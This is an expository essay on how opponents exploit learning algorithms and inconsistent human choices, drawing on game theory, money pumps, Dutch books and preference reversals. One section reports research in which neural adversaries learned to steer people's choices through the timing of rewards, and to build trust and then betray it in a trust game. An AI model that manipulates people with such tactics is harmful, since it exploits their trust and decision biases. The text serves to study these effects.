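She wants him to play Right while she plays Bottom, which would earn her 2. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Middle and she gets −2. If she commits to Bottom half the time or less, neither Left nor Right earns her more than 0 on average. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

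Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and she plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The totals below are what each column would have earned the learner so far if he had played it throughout. A learner who always picks the column with the highest total behaves like this:

| Rounds | Her row | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | His column | Her payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
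| 1–500 | Top | 0 to 5 | 0 to −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | 5 to 0 | −500 to −495 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | 0 to −495 | −495 to 0 | 0 | Right | 2 |

She earns 990, almost 1 a round, from a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. A mean-based learner who randomises will switch more gradually, so she loses some rounds to the switch, but the share of rounds lost this way shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

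She earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but uses them to give Middle such a bad record that it takes the whole second half to recover, even though Middle is his best response in every round of that half. He ends with 0, and no single column would have earned him more, so he has no regret.

This is less clearly exploitation than the auction was. He could have earned about 0.5 a round by switching to Middle at the halfway point. But he would also have earned 0 if she had committed to her Stackelberg strategy, so her extra profit leaves him no worse off than that would have. Durmann and Kleber point out that, unlike in auctions, both sides may gain in some games against mean-based learners.

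### Looking at each action separately

The learner in the example could have noticed his mistake by grouping the rounds by the action he chose. In nearly all the rounds in which he chose Right, she had chosen Bottom, and Middle would have paid him 1 each time. *Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake by comparing his earnings with what he would have earned if he had replaced each action with another every time he used it, with the replacement chosen separately for each action.

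Deng and colleagues proved that if he has no swap regret, the opponent can't earn more than her Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Over all the rounds in which he chose Right, she played some average mix of her actions. Right must have been very nearly his best response to that mix, or he would regret not swapping it for another action. Her Stackelberg value is by definition the most she can earn when he gives a best response to her mix. So she can't average more than that over those rounds, and the same argument applies to each of his other actions.

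The example needed three columns because a learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. The only possible swaps are to use the first action throughout, to use the second throughout, or to exchange the two, and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the regrets for the other two.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had already found a way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so anyone who can run an algorithm can use this defence. But the stronger guarantee isn't always worth having. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found games in which a player facing an opponent with no swap regret never does worse, and sometimes does better, with only the weaker no-regret guarantee. They also showed that when two players both learn without swap regret, at least one of them could earn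 considerably more by committing to a Stackelberg strategy in almost every game where every equilibrium requires someone to randomise.

### What the opponent has to know

In Deng and colleagues' results, the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, asked what happens if she knows only her own. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and so look the same to her. Whatever method she uses, some no-regret algorithm keeps her a fixed amount per round below her Stackelberg value in one of the two games. The learner can hide his payoffs because no-regret learning allows him a small amount of error.

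The opponent can still steer the learner if she knows more about how he learns. Zhang and colleagues worked out two cases, one in which he has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would give him the higher payoff, and one in which she knows his updating rule and the size of his steps. In both cases she can use a small share of the rounds to estimate his payoffs and then steer him, leaving some margin for error.

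A slow learner may also be hard for an opponent to study. Brown and colleagues give a class of games in which the number of rounds she needs to discover her Stackelberg strategy grows only polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if he is mean-based. This is presumably because a mean-based learner responds to a new test only once it outweighs everything he has already seen. Even an opponent who knows everything may be unable to work out her best plan. Finding a Stackelberg strategy is computationally easy, but according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), finding the best full sequence of play against a given learner is hard.

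### An adversary trained on human choices

Nobody can write down a person's updating rule, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate people. The network predicts someone's next choice from the sequence of their past choices and rewards. They trained it on data from people doing a task in the ordinary way. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate the network, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. They tested the adversary on new volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

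They did this with three tasks. In the first, a bandit task (named after the slot machine), people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and a smiley face worth one cent appeared when they won. The adversary tried to make people prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the session. It decided whether each square would win before seeing the person's choice. The imitation network had learned from 484 earlier participants. The 157 new participants who faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time.

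In simulations against the network, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary used up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them. It also rewarded the target less often, to save some wins for later, and added a few extra when the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back, so the adversary put a win on that square just after they had left it.

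It did this without making the target any better. But the 70% figure doesn't measure a loss, because someone who always chose the target would have won 25 times, the same as the average for someone who tossed a coin before each choice. The experiment shows that an opponent can steer people's preferences through the timing of rewards alone. How much this harms them depends on what the opponent wants to use the preference for.

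The second task measured mistakes. In each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar, except in the one trial in ten when the shape was a signal not to. The adversary could choose only when those exceptions came, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the exceptions at random times. The adversary moved the exceptions towards the end of the session, where people had made more errors in the training data, but kept them spread out. Bunching them together would probably have put people on their guard.

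Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that an increase of 23% is modest, but the adversary could change neither the number of exceptions nor what they looked like. A person's average accuracy in this task evidently depends on the order of the trials as well as on their mix.

The third task is closest to the deceptions in the previous section. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and passes any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee returns as much of it as he likes. People played the investor. The network learned to imitate investors from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random, and the adversary was trained on this imitation to earn as much as possible. It then played against 209 other people. It repaid generously at first, sometimes returning 75% of a small investment to encourage a larger one, then cut its repayments sharply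 and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. It learned to build trust and then betray it through practice, without being programmed to do so.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. In a test with 155 people, the earnings gap was smaller with this adversary than with random repayment.

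The adversaries relied on fairly specific knowledge of the learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained one against a simple learning algorithm, Q-learning, it got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. The same adversary's success rate was only 58% against the network that imitated people, and the adversary trained for people had a success rate of only 55% against Q-learning. In the bandit and trust tasks, the adversaries also did somewhat worse against real people than against the networks that imitated them. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theory, in which steering a learner depends on knowing how they learn.

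In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined what such adversaries change. They fitted much smaller networks, with only four internal units, and looked at the tendency each network settles into after each kind of outcome. In the bandit task, the adversary significantly shifted these tendencies only for unrewarded choices, and for one of the squares the tendency changed sign. Responses to rewards changed little. This fits the tactic of making the target's rewards less frequent, which works only if people tolerate going unrewarded.

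People's ordinary behaviour partly predicted how susceptible they were. The correlation between a person's baseline pattern and the size of the disruption was −0.60. These measures come from a model fitted to behaviour, so they show where the pattern of choices changed but not what people were thinking.

### Predicting people at rock-paper-scissors

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to pick each move at random with equal probability, and nobody can beat it on average. But people are bad at producing random sequences, as *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes.

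In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students each play 300 rounds against a program. The students knew they were playing a computer and earned money for winning. The program contained several simple predictors, one that guessed the student's next move from the last move, another from the last two, and so on up to five, or up to ten for some students. In every round the program used whichever predictor had done best recently, so it could switch when a student changed habits.

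The program beat more than 95% of the students and finished about 37 wins ahead on average. Different predictors worked best against different students, but predictors that used the last two to six moves did best overall. A student playing at random could expect to earn 50 yuan, including 5 for turning up, while the average student earned about 44.50. The student who did worst among those described in detail won 47 rounds, lost 198 and earned about 27 yuan.

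Most of the students lost a little more than a tenth of what they would have earned by playing randomly. How much an exploiter can gain in this game is limited by how predictable the other person's moves are, so someone who chose each move by rolling a die could not be exploited.

People can also spot patterns in an opponent's play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports data from a version of the game with modified payoffs. For 36 of 90 people, the next move depended measurably on whether they had just won, lost or drawn. But when people played two simple programs that each chose moves by a fixed rule based on the previous result, they finished about two wins ahead of one program and six ahead of the other.

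### Extortion and refusal

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent has a different kind of power because she can reward and punish. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that some strategies, which they called extortionate, give their user a fixed and unequal share of whatever the two players earn beyond the payoff for mutual defection. These strategies also make full cooperation the other player's most profitable response.

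*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such strategies on 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg, with the payoffs used above. Each student played 60 rounds against a program without being told what kind of opponent it was. The harshest program defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time if both players had cooperated in the previous round, 54% of the time if it had defected while the student cooperated, and never if the student had defected.

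A student who always cooperated with this program would earn about 19 cents a round on average, while the program would earn about 37. If the student always defected, both would earn 10 cents. To earn more money, the students should therefore have cooperated.

Students facing one of the two extortionate programs cooperated in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for those facing one of two generous programs, which were designed never to earn more than their opponents. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds. The harshest program still earned more than its opponents (19.2 cents a round against 12.8), but only about half of what it would have earned from a compliant student. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

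According to Hilbe and colleagues, cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the harshest program 2.9 cents. They interpret the students' refusals to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. Alternatively, the students may not have worked out in 60 rounds that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives, yet the students learned to cooperate with them.

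A strict no-regret learner would have refused too, but for a different reason. Against any fixed record of play, defecting pays more than cooperating in every round, so he would end up defecting almost always. He can't see that his opponent would cooperate more if he did. This makes him immune to extortion, but it also leaves him with 10 cents a round when he could have had 19.

A later experiment helps to show whether people resist extortion out of pride or because they learn slowly. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) varied both the number of rounds and whether people knew that they were playing a computer. Among people who didn't know, generosity earned more than extortion over 60 rounds, as in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, and its advantage was even larger over 500, so more time to learn didn't make them give in. Among people who did know,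 the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 extortion earned clearly more, at 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26. People seem to resist a person who treats them unfairly, but to accept the same terms from a machine once they have had time to learn that resisting gains them nothing.

Human extortioners face similar limits. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation broke down in the other games. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players and came out ahead only because of an outside bonus of €10. Punishment by their victims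 didn't make the extortioners cooperate more.

Refusal works less well if the extortioner can replace a partner who refuses. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had this power. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. Those who didn't use extortion earned 22.1.

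## When do inconsistent choices lead to a sure loss?

Ettinger and Jehiel's deceivers profited because receivers misjudged them. An opponent can also profit from people who judge others correctly, if their preferences or probability judgements are inconsistent. In theory, he can be certain of taking money from them even after telling them exactly what he plans to do.

### Three contracts and sixty dollars

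Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job offer in 1955. Three contracts lie on the dean's desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for the lower rank. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 does.

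He already has A. The dean hints that $20 would get him C instead, so he pays. For another $20 he can exchange C for B, and for another $20 he can exchange B for A. He accepts each time because he prefers the new contract to the old one by more than $20. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

This is the same kind of money pump as the one with tea, juice and coffee. It works on anyone with circular preferences, which a committee can have even when none of its members does. The candidate must also pay for at least one exchange. Gustafsson thinks the candidate would, because somebody who really prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay some amount for it, however small.

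### Betting on rain and on no rain

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at a person's stated probabilities, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. She should then think 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both:

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
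|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Bet on no rain | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Both together | −20 cents | −20 cents |

She has paid $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. If she had given each outcome a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the two bets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. Either way, she loses the difference between 1 and the sum of her probabilities.

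If the bettor's probabilities add up to 1, nobody can make a set of bets with her that loses her money in every case. By her own probabilities, each bet at her prices has an expected gain of zero, so any set of them does too. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and the person he exploits may be a better forecaster than he is. Conversely, consistent probabilities can be badly wrong. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 can expect to lose heavily to anybody who knows the climate, but the loss isn't certain because it occasionally rains.

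### Seeing it coming

One objection is that people can refuse. The woman could add up the two prices before she buys, and the candidate could ask where the dean's offers are leading. The pump shows that something is wrong with the candidate's preferences only if he is able to find out. This is because, as *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) points out, losing to someone who has more information is not a sign of irrationality.

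Suppose the dean announces all three offers at the start. The candidate can then use *backward induction*, which means working out what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. If he holds B by then, he will pay to exchange it for A. Taking B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A and having paid $60. He would rather keep C, for which he has paid $20, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and stops. The dean has made $20, but the candidate has a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

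In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz gets round this by making the exploiter persistent. There are still three offers, but whenever the candidate refuses one, the dean repeats it next time. To keep the sums short, suppose only the exchange of B for A costs anything.

- At the third offer, the candidate will accept whatever it is, because the dean always offers him something he prefers to what he has.
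- At the second offer, he may be holding C. If he accepts, he gets B and then pays for A. If he refuses, he keeps C and then gets B. He would rather pay for A than have B, so he accepts. If he is still holding A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he accepts then too.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore means paying for A in the end, while refusing means getting B. He accepts.

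He makes all three trades knowing where they lead. Sobel, a philosopher who thinks some circular preferences can be reasonable, observes in *Money Pumps* that this scheme ruins a person precisely because he reasons backwards.

### Paying to be left alone

Critics replied that backward induction requires too much of the candidate. To decide about the first offer, he has to predict what he would do after refusing it. But by his own reasoning, refusing it would be irrational, so he has to predict how he would choose after making a mistake. The critics questioned why he should trust himself to choose well from then on.

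Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answered with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the series. The candidate holds A, and the dean makes him these offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. If he refuses that, exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. If he refuses that too, exchange A for C, free of charge.

At the third offer he would take C. At the second he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first he is choosing between B and A less $20. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays the dean $20 to keep a contract he already had.

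This time the candidate never has to trust his own judgement after making a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. He could then still trust his judgement at the second offer, where he would take B because going on to the third would get him only C. But he would rather pay for A than have B, so refusing the first offer can't have been rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer series of offers in which he loses more than a million dollars in a single payment, if a difference of one cent never changes which of two contracts he prefers.

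Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* gives an example that does not rely on backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A seller offers to exchange her pint of vanilla for strawberry for a small fee, a pint of strawberry for chocolate, and a pint of chocolate for vanilla. By her own preferences, each exchange leaves her better off whichever of the others she makes, so she does not need to predict her later choices. After all three exchanges, she again has a pint of each but less money.

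Dougherty acknowledges that his money pump works only if Jones's preferences do not change with the amount she owns and accepting one offer does not cause her to accept the next. The pump also does not work on the candidate, who cannot hold three professorships at once.

### Sticking to a plan

A resolute person could decide at the start to refuse everything, and then do so. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a person, but he doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness. In his view, rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole course of action.

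Gustafsson relies on a similar principle, that the options at any point should be judged only by what can still follow from them. When the third upfront offer arrives, the candidate can have A or C. He prefers C, and the plan he made earlier hasn't changed either contract. To refuse C, he would have to give weight to the plan itself. The two sides disagree about whether that is reasonable, and they can't settle it by designing another money pump.

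A related escape is to say that the candidate minds being cheated. He then finds a contract he had to pay for when he could have kept it for free worse than the same contract bought honestly, so he can refuse the dean without going against his preferences. Gustafsson replies that if every such difference counts, no series of choices is ever inconsistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that it is irrational to care about what one could have kept. That may be so, but people do care. In an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, students gave up money rather than cooperate with an extortionate program, and the dean could not exploit a candidate who reacted to him in the same way.

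### Exploitable and exploited

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational, not that people who have them actually lose money.

Rabinowicz even questions whether being exploitable makes a person irrational. He compares his pump with a Dutch book against people who violate Reflection, which roughly requires a person's probabilities today to agree with the ones they expect to have tomorrow. Both schemes work only if the exploiter is persistent. But violating Reflection can be sensible. A man who expects that after five pints he will feel sure he can drive home safely shouldn't be sure of it now. A bookmaker could profit from the difference between his sober and drunken opinions, but that doesn't give the man a reason to change his sober one.

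Someone can exploit an inconsistency only if they know about it, control which offers come up, and have no competitor who could make a better offer. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that no study of circular preferences had led to a money pump, but this is limited reassurance because most experimenters who study such preferences don't try to make money from them. Some economists have tried to make money from a different inconsistency.

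### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like this one, which later researchers used many times:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* reports three experiments in which people chose between the two bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Each pair had a P bet, which nearly always wins, and a $ bet, which usually loses but pays much more when it wins. Many people chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern called *preference reversal*. The opposite pattern, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, is rare.

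Slovic and Lichtenstein attribute preference reversals to people using different methods for the two tasks. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so the $16 raises the price. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, likewise concluded that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. They argue that payoffs carry more weight in pricing because prices and payoffs are both in money.

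Tversky and colleagues also found that circular preferences couldn't adequately explain the reversals. People rank bets differently depending on whether they are asked to choose between them or to name a price for each, even though their choices alone aren't circular. An opponent can decide which question to ask.

Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work, but reversals were about as common when people played for real money.

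The corresponding money pump takes three steps. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet to the $ bet but values the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. A trader sells her the $ bet for $6, lets her exchange it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $4. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

In a recorded interview from the early research, an experimenter confronted a subject with this contradiction. The subject preferred bet B to bet A but valued B at 400 points and A at 550. When pressed to lower the valuation of A, the subject refused, saying it "wouldn't be right". The experimenter then proposed a money pump, which at those valuations would take 150 points from the subject each round.

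However, the pump works only if people will buy at the price they would sell for, and often they won't. In experiments, people regularly demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap is itself an inconsistency, but it can protect them from the pump. If the woman would sell the $ bet for $6 but pay only $3.50 for it, the trader would take $3.50 from her, exchange the bets, pay her $4 and lose 50 cents.

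### When experimenters did the trading

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, studied this kind of trading in the laboratory, as did Chu and Chu (1990) later in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Chu and Chu required subjects to trade at the prices they had named, so nobody could avoid the loss by refusing to buy. In each round of trading, a subject lost the difference between the two prices, like the $2 in the example.

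Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review what followed. Chu and Chu's subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, both for the pairs of bets that had cost them money and for new pairs. In 2003, Todd Cherry and two colleagues found that people applied the lesson even to imaginary lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People changed their answers mainly by putting lower prices on the $ bet. Four years later, Cherry and Jason Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of taking people's money.

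Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from this. It's easy to learn from an obvious loss a few minutes after the choice that caused it. Outside the laboratory, they say, only confidence tricksters pump people so openly, and people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent. If they are right, someone who avoids every doorstep swindle can still be exploited by an opponent who uses a different approach.

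In ordinary markets, only some mistakes lose money. Suppose a bet is worth £5 to a woman, but she bids £8 for it in an auction where all winners pay the same price, which is below their bids. If that price is £6, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If it's £4, she gains £1 and doesn't learn that she bid too much.

In Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), reversals appeared in the first round of repeated auctions, but after five rounds the typical pattern of choosing the P bet and overpricing the $ bet had gone. Repeated auctions therefore seemed enough to make people consistent, but Loomes and colleagues suggest that the change came from how the auctions set prices. Subjects stated the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the second-lowest of these became the market price. With more than three sellers, that is below the median asking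 price. People who are unsure what a bet is worth tend to move their own price towards the last market price, and they are less sure about the $ bet. Its price would therefore fall more, making reversals rarer without anybody learning to be consistent.

Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect in their own experiment. As the markets went on, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, so it gave people less protection. But their preference reversals did not decay, so a trader could still use this inconsistency against them.

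In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examine older data and report that people's choices agree better with the prices they state when the payment scheme rewards them for stating their true values. Under such schemes, a model of people with stable preferences who sometimes make errors fits the data as well as any model could. But it makes little difference to an opponent who can recognise the errors whether they come from unstable preferences or carelessness.

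### The money pump in a shopping basket

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum looked for inconsistency in ordinary shopping, and in 2011 proposed a way to put a price on it. Suppose that a household buys these baskets in two weeks:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £3 | £2 | 6 coffee, 4 tea | £26 | £24 |
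| Week 2 | £2 | £3 | 4 coffee, 6 tea | £26 | £24 |

In week 1 the household could have bought the other basket and kept £2, so it apparently preferred the one with more coffee. In week 2 it apparently preferred the one with more tea. A trader who knew its habits and had some stock to start with could buy the tea-heavy basket in week 1 and the coffee-heavy basket in week 2 for a total of £48, and sell the household the baskets it wants for £52. His £4 profit is 7.7% of what the household spends, a percentage called the *money pump index*.

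Echenique and his colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records from about 500 American households. Most households made some inconsistent choices, but the average index was only about 6%, and measurement error could explain some of the inconsistencies.

The index is hard to compute and interpret. The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of purchases, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that there is probably no efficient way to compute the index's average or median over all of them. They proposed using the largest and smallest values, which a computer can find quickly. It's also hard to tell an inconsistent household from one whose tastes changed between the two weeks. Nobody actually took money from these households in this way. To gain a few pounds a week from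 each, a trader would have had to know its purchases in advance and intercept it before it reached the shop.

### One moneylender or many

Laibson and Yariv (2007) make the strongest case that people are safe from a sure loss. In *Safety in Markets*, they prove that in a perfectly competitive economy no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, however mistaken she is about her own future behaviour.

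Here is an example of how that works. A woman will receive £300 this month, £200 next month and £100 in the month after. She always gives the current month twice the weight of each later month. If she spends *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃*, she judges the plan in month 1 by

ln *c₁* + ½ ln *c₂* + ½ ln *c₃*,

where the logarithms mean that an extra pound matters less the more she already has. In month 2 she judges what remains by ln *c₂* + ½ ln *c₃*. In month 1 she would therefore like to spend equal amounts in months 2 and 3, but when month 2 arrives she would like to spend twice as much straight away as in month 3.

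A lender with no competitors can offer a borrower the cheapest plan that she finds just as good as her current one, then do the same a month later. If there are many lenders and the interest rate is zero, she can move money between months without losing any of it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her income | £300 | £200 | £100 | £600 |
| Single lender, first deal | £291 | £146 | £146 | £583 |
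| Single lender, second deal | £291 | £184 | £92 | £567 |
| Many lenders, first deal | £300 | £150 | £150 | £600 |
| Many lenders, second deal | £300 | £200 | £100 | £600 |

The single lender takes £33 from her and leaves her with less money in every month. With many lenders, her preferences are the same and she still changes her mind, but she ends up where she began because any lender who tried to charge her for it would lose her to a cheaper one.

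Now suppose every change costs £5, even though there are many lenders. In month 1 the new plan is worth more than £5 to her, so she pays. In month 2 she pays another £5 to go back. She can then spend £297.50, £195 and £97.50, which is less than her income in every month. She makes the first payment only because she doesn't expect to change her mind. If she did, she would see that the payment was wasted and leave her income alone. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) likewise conclude that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour.

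The theorem also assumes that a person's satisfaction in one month doesn't depend on what she consumed in another, which rules out habits and addictions. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that gives the same protection, but a consumer whose tastes change is not guaranteed that protection in general.

### Profits that competition leaves alone

In Laibson and Yariv's economy, people may be wrong about themselves, but they know what they are buying and what it costs. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, drop the assumption that people know what they are buying. Their buyers ask one person who has already bought a lottery how it turned out, and buy it if that person did well.

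A ticket that costs £3 and pays £10 one time in five is worth £2 on average. If newcomers decide by asking one earlier buyer how they did, one in five will happen to ask a winner, buy a ticket and lose an average of £1. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same kind of exploitation can occur in a market, through speculation in an asset that has no value of its own. Buyers judge the asset by a single earlier buyer's profit, so people can keep trading it.

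In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson dropped the assumption that people know the full price and asked why competition doesn't get rid of hidden charges, such as high prices for hotel minibars and printer cartridges. Suppose a hotel room costs £100 a night to provide, and the hotel makes £30 on extras from each guest who doesn't think about them. Experienced guests avoid these charges, but would pay £5 to be spared the trouble. If half of all guests are unaware, the hotel makes an average of £15 a guest on extras, so competition pushes the advertised price down to £85.

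An honest rival could pay to advertise a room for £100 with no hidden charges and explain how the first hotel's charges work, but it would gain no customers. Experienced guests already avoid the charges, so the first hotel costs them only £85 plus £5 worth of trouble. Unaware guests pay £115 there and would save £15 by moving to the rival. But once the rival has explained the charges, these guests can avoid them too, and are also better off at the first hotel.

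This changes when few guests are unaware. If only a tenth are, the extras bring in £3 a guest and the advertised price is £97. Experienced guests then face a cost of £102, and the honest hotel attracts them. Hidden charges survive in this model when the share of unaware guests multiplied by the hidden charge exceeds the cost of avoiding it. Competition holds the hotels' profits at zero, as it does for Laibson and Yariv's lenders, but the unaware guests pay for everyone else's discount.

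Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's 2006 study of gym contracts shows how much people can lose even when prices are openly displayed. They followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, they each missed about $600 in savings. Monthly contracts renewed automatically until cancelled, and members who had one were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a full year.

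DellaVigna and Malmendier think that most members overestimated how often they would go and how promptly they would cancel. Some may have paid the flat fee deliberately, hoping that free visits would make them go more often, but that doesn't explain why members who could leave every month stayed longer than those who couldn't. A gym membership fits the exception in Yariv and Laibson's earlier paper, though it isn't quite a Dutch book, because members did get some exercise for their money. Cancelling took some effort, members couldn't sell unused visits, and they were wrong about what they would do next month.

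## Are groups more consistent than the people in them?

Someone who fears exploitation can ask other people to help decide. Suppose the wholesaler takes on two partners, and the three of them vote on which customers should get credit. Each partner judges independently and gets 30% of customers wrong. The majority is wrong when two of them are wrong or all three are. If each person's error rate is *p*, the probability of this is

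3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which comes to 0.216 when *p* is 0.3. The vote has cut the error rate from 30% to 21.6%. But if each partner gets 60% of customers wrong, the formula gives 0.648, so the vote has made things worse. Larger groups strengthen both effects:

| Each member's error rate | Three vote | Five vote | Eleven vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

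If business partners all learned their trade at the same firm and misjudge the same customers, voting won't correct their errors, because voting only helps when they make different mistakes.

A group's average error rate can also hide the second effect. Suppose each partner misjudges 5% of ordinary customers but 80% of smooth talkers, and one customer in twenty is a smooth talker.

| | One partner's error rate | Error rate of a vote by three |
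|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 5% | 0.7% |
| Smooth talkers | 80% | 89.6% |
| Natural mix | 8.8% | 5.2% |

With the natural mix of customers, voting eliminates two fifths of the errors. But a swindler who knows the effect smooth talkers have will always pose as one, and against him the three partners do worse by voting than any of them would alone.

### Voting on two related choices

It takes at least two choices to be inconsistent. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices in which many people contradict expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the theory, people value each possible outcome, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Here is such a pair:

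| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | €8 for certain | 20% chance of €25, 60% chance of €8 |
| Second choice | 40% chance of €8 | 20% chance of €25 |

The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options lose a 60% chance of €8. Under the theory, a person should therefore choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Switching in either direction is inconsistent with the theory.

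A group that decides by majority vote can be inconsistent even when most of its members are consistent. For example, in a group of three, Anna always votes for the safe option, Ben always votes for the risky one, and Carla votes for the safe option first and the risky one second. Carla sides with Anna in the first vote and with Ben in the second, so the group chooses the safe option and then the risky one.

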